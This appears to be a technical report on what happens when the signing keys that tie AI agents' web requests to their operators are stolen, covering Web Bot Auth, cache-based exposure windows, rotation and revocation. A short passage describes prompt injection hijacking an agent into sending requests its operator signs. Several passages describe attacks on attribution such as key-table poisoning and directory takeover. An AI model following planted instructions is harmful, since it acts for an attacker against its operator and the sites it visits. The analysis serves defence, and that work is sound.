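# Stolen operator signing keys and the attribution of AI agents' actions: what rotation, revocation and narrow scope can contain

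## How a signature ties an agent's request to its operator

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps for someone, such as opening web pages, filling in forms and calling other services. Its operator is the company or person that runs it and is responsible for what it does. Since 2025, some operators have had their agents attach a cryptographic signature to web requests so that websites can tell whose agent sent them. Creating the signature requires the operator's secret signing key. Anyone who copies this key can send requests under the operator's name until websites stop accepting it.

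OpenAI and Google use Web Bot Auth for this, a protocol that is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September 2026 version. Adoption is partial. OpenAI signs its cloud browser's outbound requests, according to its help page for site owners, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Google signs only some requests from some of its agents, according to *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, and advises sites to keep checking the older signals as well.

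### Why operators and sites want signatures

The older signals for identifying an agent are its user-agent string and its IP address. The user-agent string is a line of text in each request that identifies the software, and any program can send any string. Scrapers copy the string of Googlebot, Google's search crawler, to pass for it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. Many honest agents drive an ordinary Chromium browser and send the same string as a person's browser would. According to *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, sites cannot tell these agents from humans by string and address.

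IP addresses are harder to fake, but they identify machines, which can pass from one customer to another. When Cloudflare, which runs proxies in front of websites, proposed signed bot traffic in May 2025, it noted that users of a privacy proxy or VPN share addresses, as do customers of a hosting platform, and that the published ranges change over time. Meunier and Major explain that when an operator rents cloud servers, the cloud platform publishes the addresses as its own and the operator publishes them again, with little to connect the operator's list to whoever is renting the machines. A dedicated block of addresses is expensive and may carry a reputation from its previous holder.

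Operators also have a commercial reason to sign their agents' requests. Sites have started blocking bots more aggressively, and well-behaved agents risk being blocked along with scrapers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) predicts a two-tiered web in which sites give identified agents access that they deny to anonymous ones. Sites want to set rate limits and rules for each operator and to know afterwards whose agent did what.

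In AI governance, experts whom Singapore convened in May 2026 also called for agents to have unique, verifiable identifiers and credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent cannot transfer. One purpose was to let others trace an action to a particular agent or deployment.

### One agent fetches one page

Before its agent sends any requests, the operator generates a key pair, which consists of a secret key, also called the signing key, and a mathematically related public key. To sign a message *m*, the operator's software computes a signature *s* = Sign(secret key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns "accept" or "reject". Changing a single character of *m* makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message without the secret key.

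The operator puts the public half in a key directory, a file at a web address it controls. The agent can now sign.

In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison recorded the headers, the lines of information sent with a web request, that ChatGPT's agent sent when it fetched one page. The user-agent string named Chrome. Another header, Signature-Agent, gave the ChatGPT domain, where a site should look for the public key. A third listed the parts of the request that the signature covered: the site's host name, the method (whether the request reads a page or submits something), the path of the page, and the Signature-Agent header. It also included an identifier for the key, a random value called a nonce, and two timestamps one hour apart, between which the signature was valid. A fourth contained the signature.

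The verifier, which is either the site or a proxy in front of it, reads the domain from the header and fetches the key directory there, unless it already has a copy. It picks the key with the matching identifier. It then uses the request as it arrived to rebuild the exact text that the agent should have signed, and checks the signature against that text. It also checks that the expiry time has not passed. Google's instructions to sites describe the same steps and tell them to keep a copy of the directory for as long as the directory's own headers allow. Keeping a copy saves a fetch on every request, but it also means that a key can go on working after the operator has deleted it.

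If the check fails, the request is invalid. If the verifier cannot reach the directory and has no copy of the key, Meunier and Major want it to treat the request as unverified, a separate outcome that counts neither for nor against the sender.

If the check passes and the directory belongs to operator X, the usual conclusion is that the request came from X's agent. Attribution here means drawing that conclusion. The verifier has established only that the signature is valid under a certain public key and that X's address publishes that key. To attribute the request to X's agent, it must also assume that nobody outside X holds the matching private key. It cannot test this assumption, which a thief can make false without changing anything the verifier can see.

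### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that *a holder* of a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not show who that holder was, that the agent is benign, or that anyone authorised the request.

A signature authenticates only the parts of a request that it covers. If it covers only the host name, it is valid for any page, method or content sent to that site until it expires. The signature Willison recorded also covered the method and path, so it was valid only for one kind of request for one page.

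The encrypted connection to the directory shows that the keys came from whoever controlled the address at the time of the fetch. It does not show that this party is honest or is the company people have in mind. A fraudster with a look-alike domain can publish a key and sign requests with it, and every check will pass.

A signature is not evidence that a language model took part in a request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity. The company whose key signs the request may also have had no say in the task. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a flight to New York. Such an agent, which often works through a remote browser, acts for that user rather than for a single company.

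*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) observes that a bad actor with its own key can sign a false declaration of its intentions. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

Authorisation, the decision to permit an action, is therefore a separate step from attribution. In the commercial product described in Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, Akamai's servers check the signature, and the site's owner then chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the traffic. But a site can also authorise requests based on attribution alone. Google's guide explains how to put its agents on an allowlist, a list of callers that a site lets in. If a site admits every request with a valid signature from a listed operator, it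 also admits requests wrongly attributed to that operator.

### Four attacks on attribution

Four attacks can make a site draw the wrong conclusion from an operator's name. The attacker holds something different in each, so each needs a different defense.

| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the verifier finds | What stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faking the name | Only the operator's public name | No signature, or an invalid one | Refusing requests that lack a valid signature |
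| Replay | A captured signature | A valid signature on the covered parts, until it expires | Short lifetimes, wider coverage, refusing repeated nonces |
| Stealing the key | The signing key | A valid signature on whatever the attacker writes | Every verifier ceasing to accept the key |
| Hijacking the agent | Influence over the agent, and no key | A valid signature made by the operator's own system | Controls on what the agent may do |

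Signatures were meant to stop others from sending requests under an operator's name. SeatGeek, a ticket seller, says it checks signatures from ChatGPT's agent because otherwise anyone could craft requests that look right. This protection works fully only if the operator signs every request. As long as Google leaves some of its agents' requests unsigned, a site cannot reject all unsigned requests that claim to come from Google, and has to check their IP addresses instead.

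Replay means resending a captured signature without having the key that made it. The attacker can use only what the operator's agent once signed, and cannot change the covered parts or extend the expiry time. An attacker who captured the signature that Willison recorded would have had at most an hour to replay it, and only for one page on one site. A verifier that stored the nonce could have rejected the signature the second time it was used.

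Key theft, the attack this report examines, removes all of these limits. The thief can sign new requests to any site, with current timestamps and fresh nonces, and these requests pass the checks that defeat a replay. *Towards an Agent-First Web* notes that whoever has a compromised key can impersonate its owner until the key is revoked.

A hijacked agent is easy to confuse with a stolen key, because in both cases a valid signature accompanies a request the operator never wanted. In prompt injection, a common form of hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The operator's system then signs the resulting request. The attribution is correct, since the request did come from the operator's agent. Rotation, which replaces a key with a new one under the same operator name, does not help, because the system will sign the hijacked agent's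 requests with the new key too. Otsuka and colleagues list injected prompts and stolen credentials as separate weaknesses.

### How a signing key differs from a password

Many agents still identify themselves with a bearer credential, a secret such as an API key or access token that works for whoever presents it. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys.

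An agent must send a bearer credential to the service at every use, so the credential can leak from the agent, the service, or a log file in between. A signing key stays with the operator, and the service receives a signature that expires. The verifier stores only the public key, so someone who steals a website's database gets no key to sign with, and the site itself cannot forge the operator's signature. A site that shared a secret with the operator could forge it, which is one reason Meunier and Major forbid shared-secret signatures in Web Bot Auth. A proof that both sides can produce does little to settle which of them produced it.

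An agent that browses the web with bearer credentials would also need a separate one for every site it visits, which Cloudflare calls impractical. Replacing the credentials gets harder as the number of sites grows.

Once stolen, however, a signing key is harder to contain than a token that belongs to a single service. A thief can use such a token only at that service, which can cancel it in its own records. A stolen signing key works at every verifier that recognises the operator, even one that has never dealt with the operator before, and the operator has to get all of them to stop accepting it. A credential's scope is the range of agents, sites, actions and times it covers, and an ordinary signing key for web requests has a wide scope.

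If an operator attaches one long-lived signature to many requests, that signature is in effect a bearer credential, because anyone who sees it can reuse it until it expires.

### From the theft to the last refresh

The exposure window is the time from the theft of a key until the last verifier stops accepting it. It has three parts:

exposure window = (detection − theft) + (removal or revocation − detection) + (last verifier's refresh − removal or revocation)

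The operator may well be slow to detect the theft, because the thief's requests go straight from the thief's machine to the sites and never appear in the operator's own traffic logs. One faint trace might be a verifier fetching the key directory on behalf of a site that the operator's agents never visit. Otherwise, the operator probably learns of the theft from a complaint or by discovering the break-in.

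The operator then removes the stolen key from the directory. Removal differs from revocation, which explicitly tells verifiers that they must no longer accept a key, whatever its expiry date. The Web Bot Auth draft provides only removal. Each verifier therefore stops accepting the key when it next refreshes its copy of the directory or when the key expires, if it has an expiry date, whichever comes first.

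In an invented example, a thief copies a key at 9:00 on Monday. The operator discovers the theft at 9:00 on Thursday and removes the key at 10:00. Meunier and Major's sample directory lets verifiers keep a copy for 86,400 seconds (one day), so a verifier that refreshed at 9:59 on Thursday will accept the thief's signatures until 9:59 on Friday. The thief can therefore use the key with that verifier for just under 97 hours: 72 before the operator discovers the theft, one before it removes the key, and nearly 24 after it has done everything the protocol allows.

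During those hours, sites hold the operator responsible for the thief's activity, such as scraping, because they attach rate limits, blocks and reputations to the address where the operator publishes its public keys. A block aimed at the thief also shuts out the operator's legitimate agents and the customers waiting on them. The operator must then convince sites that it did not make the thief's requests, even though their signatures pass every check.

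The deceived site gives a stranger whatever it meant for a known operator, and its logs record the wrong company, which misleads any investigation. The harm depends on what the site allows under that operator's name. A site that shows the same pages to unsigned visitors loses little. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* expects a two-tiered web, where sites give visitors with recognised signatures access that they deny to everyone else. A stolen key would be much more useful to a thief there.

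## What the signing specifications provide when a key is stolen

Once an operator knows that someone has copied its signing key, its options depend largely on the protocol its agents use. The rules for Web Bot Auth are in the draft by Meunier and Major. This section describes the September 2026 version, the first since the IETF's working group adopted the draft. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a version from October 2026. The rules may still change before the draft becomes a standard.

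### The address and the key belong together

In Web Bot Auth, the address in the Signature-Agent header serves as the operator's identity. Anyone can write any address there, so Meunier and Major treat the header as a claim until the verifier has fetched the address and found a key that verifies the signature. They forbid verifiers to apply any policy for that address, favourable or unfavourable, before this check succeeds. Once it succeeds, the verifier has both an address and a key, and the site can log, limit or block the address much as it would an IP address.

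By default, the address names a domain, and the verifier looks for the key directory at a fixed path that web standards reserve for this purpose. An agent may instead name a key file at another path, or a metadata document that links to one. The encrypted connection still authenticates the host, but nothing shows that the host's owner controls that path, which matters when many customers publish files on the same host.

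The verifier must look up keys by address and key identifier together. If it stored all fetched keys in one table indexed only by identifier, an attacker could publish a key at its own address and send an honest request to make the verifier store that key. The attacker could then sign a second request with the same key but name a well-known operator's address in the header. The verifier would find the key in its table and accept the signature, and the site would attribute the request to the well-known operator. Meunier and Major point out that the victim could neither detect nor stop this. The verifier never fetches the victim's directory, so rotating or removing keys there has no effect. A programming mistake at the verifier can thus cause the same false attribution as a stolen key, even though no key was stolen.

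The same public key can also appear at several addresses. At an IETF working group meeting in Montréal, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Someone who copies a public key can't sign with it, but might try to register with a verifier as its owner. To prevent this, Cloudflare told bot operators in its 2025 instructions to sign the directory response with every key the directory lists.

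### Planned rotation and emergency removal

For a planned rotation, Meunier and Major want the operator to add the new key to the directory before its agents start using it, keep the old key there until it expires, and then remove it. The address stays the same, so sites that already recognised the operator continue to do so. A verifier that holds a key but has never tied it to an address loses track of the operator, because it cannot connect the new key to the old one.

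Because the overlap between old and new keys helps a thief, Meunier and Major tell operators to remove a compromised key and publish a replacement immediately. Any of the operator's own agents that still sign with the old key will then fail at verifiers that have refreshed their copy of the published keys, so the operator has to switch all its signing machines at about the same time.

The draft defines no revocation and no way to alert verifiers, so the operator must wait for each verifier to refresh its cached keys. The operator may not know who the verifiers are, because Web Bot Auth deliberately requires no prior relationship between agents and sites. The operator can still phone or email the largest verifiers, which can block the key at once under their own policies.

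A shorter cache life speeds up the removal of a stolen key only if it was in force before the theft. A verifier that fetched the directory at nine o'clock under a one-day limit need not fetch it again until nine the next day, even if the directory has changed since.

When an operator's agent visits a site with a new key, the verifier may drop the stolen key early. The draft allows a verifier to fetch the directory again if it receives a request with a key it does not have for that address. A newer directory overrides an older one, even if the newer one lacks a key that the older one contained. Meunier and Major do not offer this as a remedy, and it would be unreliable. The extra fetch is optional, and a thief can keep to sites that the operator's agents never visit. The new key also does not trigger a fetch if the operator had already published it as a standby, because verifiers would then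 have it.

### Why a failed fetch leaves the old key in place

If a verifier refreshes and receives a valid directory that lacks a key, it must stop accepting that key. If it receives no valid directory, because the server is down or the response is malformed, Meunier and Major forbid it to discard the keys it already has. Otherwise, they explain, an operator's outage would revoke its keys at every verifier at once. Sites that admit only verified agents would then shut out all of the operator's agents, and anyone able to take the directory offline could cause this deliberately.

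The rule gives up some security for this reliability, because a verifier cannot find out during an outage whether the operator has withdrawn a key. Dropping the key would be safer if someone had stolen it, but theft is rare, and otherwise keeping the key is better for the operator's customers.

Web browsers faced a similar choice when they queried a certificate authority's server to check whether the authority had revoked a website's certificate. If the server did not answer, the browser could refuse the connection (a hard fail) or continue anyway (a soft fail). Fastly's *Addressing TLS Revocation and OCSP Challenges* reports that these servers were unreachable often enough that most clients preferred a soft fail. An attacker with a revoked certificate could then get past the check by blocking the query. The Web Bot Auth rule is less permissive than a browser's soft fail because it applies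 only to keys that the verifier has already fetched successfully.

Taking the whole directory offline after a theft does not withdraw the stolen key, because verifiers must treat an error page or a redirect as a failed fetch. The operator has to keep publishing a valid directory that omits the key.

The draft is less clear about what a verifier should do when its cached copy of the operator's directory has expired and every attempt to refresh it fails. According to one passage, verifiers stop accepting a removed key when their cached copy expires. According to another, an outage affects every verifier whose copy expires during it. Both imply that the verifier stops using the old copy, but the ban on discarding keys after a failed fetch suggests that it keeps using it. If it keeps using the old copy, the window for using a stolen key has no fixed end, and the thief benefits from keeping the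 directory offline. If it stops, the window is limited, but a long outage locks out the operator's legitimate agents.

### Calculating the exposure window

For a verifier that refreshes on time, the three parts of the exposure window can be written as delays:

exposure window = detection delay + response delay + remaining cache life

The last part is the time a verifier may still use its copy after the removal. It differs between verifiers, and the longest such time determines the full window.

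Suppose the operator notices a theft after 72 hours and removes the key 2 hours later, and the directory allows verifiers to keep copies for 24 hours. A verifier that refreshed its copy just before the removal can accept the stolen key for up to 72 + 2 + 24 = 98 hours after the theft. A verifier whose copy was already 20 hours old at the removal stops accepting it after 78 hours. A verifier with no copy has to fetch the directory, so it rejects the key from hour 74.

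The effect of a shorter cache life depends on how quickly the operator detects the theft. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) reports a default cache life of five minutes in one implementation. The table compares five minutes with a full day, for both slow and fast detection.

| Detection delay | Response delay | Cache life | Longest window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 2 hours | 24 hours | 98 hours |
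| 72 hours | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 74 hours 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 24 hours | 27 hours |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 3 hours 5 minutes |

The shorter cache life cuts the window by about a quarter if the theft goes unnoticed for three days, and by almost nine tenths if the operator notices within an hour. It therefore mainly benefits operators who detect thefts quickly, and Web Bot Auth does little to help them do so. Meunier and Major ask sites to watch for suspicious signature patterns, which makes sense because sites receive the thief's requests. But the protocol has no message for reporting such a pattern to the operator or warning other sites.

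The key in Meunier and Major's sample directory expires after 30 days, so a thief could use it for no longer than that at verifiers that enforce the expiry date, even if nobody noticed the theft.

### Sessions that outlast the key

Checking a signature on every request takes computing time, so Meunier and Major allow a site to check one signature and then issue a session credential, such as a cookie, for later requests. Because the site does not need the key for those later requests, removing the key does not end the session.

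In the 98-hour example, suppose the thief opens a session at hour 97 on a site whose sessions last 14 days. The verifier stops accepting the stolen key an hour later, but the thief can act as the operator's agent on that site until hour 433.

Meunier and Major advise that a session should last no longer than the signature that opened it and should allow only what that signature covered. Their draft does not specify how to open or limit sessions. The advice protects less against a thief who has the key than against someone who replays a captured signature, because the thief chooses the expiry time. The draft recommends that a signature last at most 24 hours. A thief who signs a request with that lifetime just before hour 98 can keep a session until about hour 122, even at a site that follows the advice.

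A site can set its own lower maximum. When it learns of a theft, it can end the forged sessions if it has recorded which key opened each session. Otherwise, it has to end all of the operator's sessions, including the legitimate ones.

### What short signature lifetimes can do

In their advice on compromised keys, Meunier and Major write that signature lifetimes are the only control that acts faster than removing the key. This is true of captured signatures, which expire on time even if a verifier's copy of the directory is a day old. Lifetimes matter here because verifiers may not use the other defense against replay, refusing repeated nonces. None of the verifiers that Singh observed checked nonces to prevent replay.

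The claim does not hold for a thief who has the key, because the thief can make a new signature whenever the last one expires. In the 98-hour example, reducing the signature lifetime from 24 hours to 60 seconds still leaves the thief 98 hours in which to sign new requests. The reduction only shortens sessions that a site ties to the signature's expiry, and only if the site refuses longer lifetimes, since the thief can set a longer lifetime than the operator does.

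Short signature lifetimes do help when an intruder can use the key but not copy it. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a proposal for naming and finding agents, recommends that operators keep their keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. An intruder on the operator's system might still be able to have the module sign requests. Once the operator shuts the intruder out, only the signatures the intruder has already collected remain usable. If the signing system sets their dates and keeps their lifetimes short, they expire well before verifiers refresh their directories.

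### Attacks that replace the key

An attacker can also sign under an operator's name without stealing its key. In a directory takeover, the attacker gains control of the web server or domain where the operator publishes its keys and adds a key of its own. Verifiers that fetch the altered directory then attribute requests signed with that key to the operator. Signing the directory response does not prevent this, because the attacker can sign it with the added key.

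Rotation does not help while the attacker still controls the directory, because the attacker can put its own key back. After the operator regains control, verifiers may still hold the attacker's version of the directory, because the draft tells them to respect the directory's cache settings and sets no maximum. If the attacker specified a cache lifetime of one year, a verifier with no limit of its own could keep accepting the false key for a year.

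An operator can detect a takeover by fetching its public directory every few minutes from an outside computer and checking for keys it did not add. This check does not reveal a key theft, because stealing a key does not change the directory. It can also miss a takeover if the attacker sends the altered directory only to selected verifiers.

The attacker may also deceive the verifier about which server it has reached, without touching the operator's server. The verifier relies on a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that a key belongs to the operator's domain. An attacker who has a false certificate for that domain and can redirect the verifier's connection can present its own directory as the operator's. The operator's real directory remains unchanged, so a check from another network finds nothing wrong.

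| | Key theft | Directory takeover | False certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A copy of the signing key | Control of the directory's server or domain | A certificate for the domain and a way to redirect verifiers |
| What the operator sees in its directory | Nothing unusual | An added or replaced key | Nothing unusual |
| What the operator must do first | Remove the key and publish a new one | Regain control and publish a clean directory | Ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate |
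| What can prolong the attack | Cached copies of the old directory | Cached copies of the altered directory, with a lifetime the attacker chose | Cached copies of the false directory, with a lifetime the attacker chose |

### Hosted directories and redistributed keys

Many small operators run their agents on home connections or temporary cloud machines and have no stable web server where they can publish keys. Singh, who works on an implementation of this approach at Airlock Protocol, proposes hosted directories, in which one company publishes the public keys of many operators while each operator keeps its own signing key. In the existing practice, by contrast, a hosting platform holds the signing keys and signs its customers' traffic, so an intruder there could obtain many customers' keys at once.

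A host with many customers has to withdraw keys routinely, so Singh recommends cache lifetimes of minutes rather than a day. Verifiers can ask whether the directory has changed since their last fetch, so frequent checks take few resources. Hosting also adds a delay, because the operator has to ask the host to withdraw the key. Singh wants each host to state the longest it can take, after such a request, to remove the key from everything it serves. In the window formula, this time is part of the response delay.

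Operators who share a host's key directory may all be affected when one operator's key is stolen. According to Singh, at least one widely deployed verifier program attributes all the keys in a directory to a single agent identity. If a thief used one customer's key for abuse, sites using that program might block or limit all of the host's customers. Singh recommends giving each customer a directory at its own subdomain, which existing verifiers treat as separate.

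According to Singh, the defining security property of this model is that an intruder at the host does not obtain the customers' signing keys. But as Singh acknowledges, the intruder can still publish a new key under a customer's name, and verifiers will attribute the intruder's requests to that customer until the host corrects the directory. Singh proposes an append-only log of all changes to the directories, which would let customers discover such a key afterwards.

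Some verifiers may take keys from lists that others compile instead of fetching directories. A stolen key then remains on the list until the compiler publishes a new edition. Meunier and Major propose publishing lists more often. A list of directory addresses avoids this delay because the verifier still fetches the keys itself. Meunier and Major cite the registry proposed by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, as an example. A proxy that regularly fetches directories for the sites behind it is not redistributing keys in this sense, and a single refresh there can end the use of a stolen key at all of those sites.

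The draft requires an unexpired proof before a verifier attributes a request to an address based on a redistributed key. The proof is a signature over the domain name and the directory's contents, made with the listed key. A thief who has the key can therefore make a new proof, dated after the operator removed the key. The draft gives newer evidence precedence over older evidence, so a verifier that received this proof through a careless or dishonest list could start accepting the stolen key again. The verifier has to trust that the list's compiler fetched the directory from the operator's domain.

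### What other specifications offer

Several research proposals include the explicit revocation that Web Bot Auth lacks. In *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, an organisation that vouches for agents publishes a list of its revoked keys at a fixed address, and verifiers check the list before accepting anything signed with that organisation's keys. A stolen key affects only agents vouched for by the organisation it was stolen from.

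*Agent Control Protocol* (2026), which describes a system for approving agents' actions, has institutions mark a compromised key as revoked, with no overlap between the old key and the new one. Revocation takes effect only when a verifier observes it. Until then, the verifier cannot distinguish what the thief signs from what the institution signs. The protocol also cannot undo completed actions.

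In *Notarized Agents* (2026), services sign receipts for agents' actions, and a table lists each revoked key and when it was revoked. People checking the receipts may cache the main key registry for up to 24 hours. If they refresh the revocation table no more often than that, a revocation takes as long to reach them as a key removal would under Web Bot Auth's sample settings.

An explicit revocation distinguishes a revoked key from one that left the directory because it reached the end of its planned life. But it stops a thief sooner than removing the key from the directory only if verifiers check for revocations more often than they would refresh the directory, or if someone sends them revocations directly.

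Industry specifications use signatures for different purposes, which affects what a thief can do with a stolen key. Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, lets an operator sign its agent card, a file that describes what an agent can do and where to reach it. A thief with the signing key could sign a false card that directs other agents to the thief's server. But the signature covers only the card, so it does not authenticate each request the agent later sends.

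Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, uses signed web requests much as Web Bot Auth does, so that merchants can recognise approved shopping agents. If merchants look up the keys in a central registry, the registry's owner can withdraw a stolen key for all of them in one place. Merchants that keep copies of the registry still have to refresh them.

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in 2025, uses signed mandates to record the purchases a user has authorised. A thief who has only the operator's signing key cannot supply the user's signature on a mandate. This limits what the thief can do with the key wherever a merchant or payment company requires a mandate, but it does not shorten the time the key remains usable.

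The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework comes closest to providing the missing channel between operators and verifiers. It lets one organisation send another signed notices about security events, either by pushing them as the events occur or by holding them for collection. A related OpenID standard defines a notice for changes to a credential, including its revocation. If an operator pushed such a notice to a verifier and the verifier acted on it immediately, the window in the earlier example would shrink from 98 hours to about 74.

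However, the two organisations have to set up this connection in advance and agree on how a notice identifies the operator's key. Web Bot Auth requires no such arrangement, so an agent can visit a site that has had no prior contact with its operator. Push notices could therefore work between large operators and the proxies that check signatures for many sites, but they are unlikely to reach every small site that checks signatures itself. Singh considers such signals useful between directory hosts and high-volume verifiers, but leaves them out of the proposal.

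### Permitted behaviour and actual behaviour

A specification shows what behaviour is required, recommended or permitted, but not what verifiers actually do. Meunier and Major only recommend that verifiers refresh their copy of a directory when it expires, so the 98-hour figure is an upper limit only for verifiers that follow this recommendation. Another verifier might keep a removed key for a week.

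In July 2026, Singh observed deployed verifiers departing from the drafts. The protocol draft specified a newer format for the Signature-Agent header, but at least one major verifier accepted only the older format. None of the verifiers Singh observed enforced signatures on directory responses, although Cloudflare had instructed bot operators in 2025 to provide them. Singh does not report how many verifiers the observations cover or how long any of them kept accepting a key after its removal.

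The working group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* announcement, also commits the group to producing a document on operational matters, including key management. That document could recommend a maximum cache life for directories and specify how long a verifier may use an expired copy during an outage.

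## How rotation, expiry and revocation limit the time a stolen key works, in theory

Scheduled rotation limits how long a stolen key works, even if nobody notices the theft, because the operator removes the key from the directory on a planned date. Adding new keys while leaving the old ones in the directory does not limit that time.

Removal and revocation can stop a thief much sooner, but only after somebody has detected the theft. Expiry needs neither detection nor a message, because each verifier can compare the key's expiry date with its own clock. But if the operator misses a renewal, verifiers reject its own agents.

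### A 30-day key stolen at a random moment

The sample key in Meunier and Major's draft is valid for 30 days. Suppose an operator replaces its key every 30 days, a thief copies one at a random moment, and nobody notices. The thief can use the key until it expires. The time left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 days, so the thief has 15 days of use on average.

Cached copies of the key directory can keep a stolen key working after it expires. The draft tells operators to remove expired keys, but it does not clearly require verifiers to enforce the expiry date printed in the directory. A verifier that relies on removal alone may accept the key until its cached copy runs out, up to a day later with the sample's settings. A stolen key would then work for between 15 and 16 days on average, and for 31 days at most.

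| Key replaced every | Replacements per year | Average use left, before cache life | Longest use, with a one-day cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | about 4 | 45 days | 91 days |
| 30 days | about 12 | 15 days | 31 days |
| 7 days | about 52 | 3.5 days | 8 days |
| 1 day | 365 | 12 hours | 2 days |

Replacing keys more often proportionally shortens the time a stolen key works, until the key's lifetime gets close to the cache lifetime. Below that point, most of the remaining time comes from old cached copies of the directory, so the operator would do better to shorten the cache lifetime first.

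The average of 15 days depends on when the theft happens. A thief who can choose the moment will copy the key just after a rotation and have nearly the full 30 days. Irregular rotation also helps thieves, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long period than in a short one. If *T* is the length of a period, then

average use left = (average of *T*²) ÷ (2 × average of *T*)

An operator that alternates between using a key for 10 days and for 50 days replaces its key every 30 days on average. But a thief would have an average of about 21.7 days of use left, instead of the 15 days under a fixed 30-day schedule.

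A more important assumption is that the thief has lost access and cannot take the next key. An intruder who can still read the signing machine will copy each new key as it arrives, whatever the rotation schedule. Even a single break-in may give the thief two keys, because an operator that publishes its next public key early already has the matching secret key. If the operator creates the next key a week early and stores it beside the current one, a thief who breaks in during that week gets another 30 days. The chance of this is 7 in 30, which raises the thief's average time with a working key from 15 days to 22. If the next key is stored beside the current one from the start, the average is 45 days.

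### When the verifier cannot get an answer

Revocation works only if the verifier learns that the key has been revoked. Most of the thinking about what to do when the verifier can't find out comes from web browsers, which used to ask certificate authorities whether a certificate had been revoked through a service called OCSP. If no answer came, a browser could continue (a soft fail) or refuse the connection (a hard fail).

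Suppose a thief has stolen an online shop's key and controls the network in a café. The shop has noticed the theft, and the certificate authority has revoked the shop's certificate. A customer in the café tries to open the shop's site but reaches the thief's computer, which sends the shop's real certificate. The browser asks the authority whether the certificate is still valid, but the thief blocks the query. A soft-fail browser gets no reply and shows the page anyway. A thief generally has to divert a victim's traffic to use a stolen website key, and a thief who can do that can often block the query too, so soft-fail checking often fails when it is needed.

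A hard-fail browser would refuse a page whenever it couldn't check if the certificate had been revoked, but browser makers had reasons not to build one. *Towards Short-Lived Certificates* (Topalovic, Saeta and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a traveller who has to pay for airport internet access on a secure page. The browser can't reach the certificate authority until the traveller has paid, so a hard fail would make paying impossible. An outage at one authority would also block every site that uses its certificates. Even when revocation queries worked, 91.7% took more than a tenth of a second, according to an earlier measurement the paper cites.

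A revocation check can also return a wrong answer. The certificate-status service of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, kept returning "good" well after attackers broke in.

A soft fail is less dangerous for agents' signing keys than in a browser. A thief can send signed agent requests straight to websites without intercepting traffic between the verifier and the operator's directory, so blocking the verifier's check takes a second attack, such as knocking the directory offline. A hard fail still risks locking out the operator's own agents during an outage.

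As a middle course, a verifier can rely on the last good answer for a fixed time and then refuse the key. If each answer lasts six hours, a thief can use the key for at most six hours after it is revoked, even if they block every later check. The answer then works as a short-lived credential, so the verifier may not need separate revocation.

### Can short expiry replace revocation?

A key directory ties a key to a name much as a certificate does, so the old dispute over how to revoke certificates applies fairly well to directories. In the 1990s, certificate authorities commonly revoked certificates by publishing a signed list of them, perhaps once a week. Rivest, in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), thought these lists could be eliminated in most cases.

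Rivest's main argument was that the verifier should decide how recent the evidence must be, because the verifier carries the risk. For example, an electronic badge checker guarding a sensitive room may need evidence of employment that is at most a day old, which a weekly revocation list cannot provide. If the signer's certificate was too old, the signer would fetch a newer one. Rivest preferred certificates guaranteed "good until the expiration date. Period", because the verifier never has to check whether they have been revoked.

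Since an issuer can't always promise that much, he also proposed a certificate that is guaranteed for one period and probably still good for a second. During the second period, a verifier could accept the certificate when little was at stake and ask for a fresh one otherwise. In Web Bot Auth, by contrast, the operator's directory sets the cache life, while the site bears much of the risk. But a cautious site can fetch the directory again before the cached copy expires.

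Rivest treated key theft separately from expiry. The owner of a stolen key would sign a "suicide note" declaring it dead, and bureaus would collect these notes and share them with each other. A signer would then present the signature with a recent "certificate of health" from its bureau, stating that the bureau had received no evidence of a compromise. A site could demand a certificate from the past hour. This does away with revocation lists, but it still relies on news of the theft, so it can't work until someone knows the key was stolen.

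*A response to "Can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"* (McDaniel and Rubin, 2001) addressed Rivest's case against the lists point by point. *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation* (Li and Feigenbaum) commented on both papers and treated revocation as risk management. Li and Feigenbaum blamed flawed thinking about revocation for needlessly costly and confusing schemes.

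Topalovic and colleagues revived the idea in 2012, when Google was about to switch off OCSP queries in its Chrome browser. They proposed certificates that last four days, which was the average time that browsers kept an OCSP answer. A website's server would download a new one every day. To revoke, the authority would simply stop issuing them, and the last one would run out. Browsers already reject expired certificates without asking anyone, so a thief has no query to block. (Users can click through the warning, which is why the paper recommends a strict refusal.)

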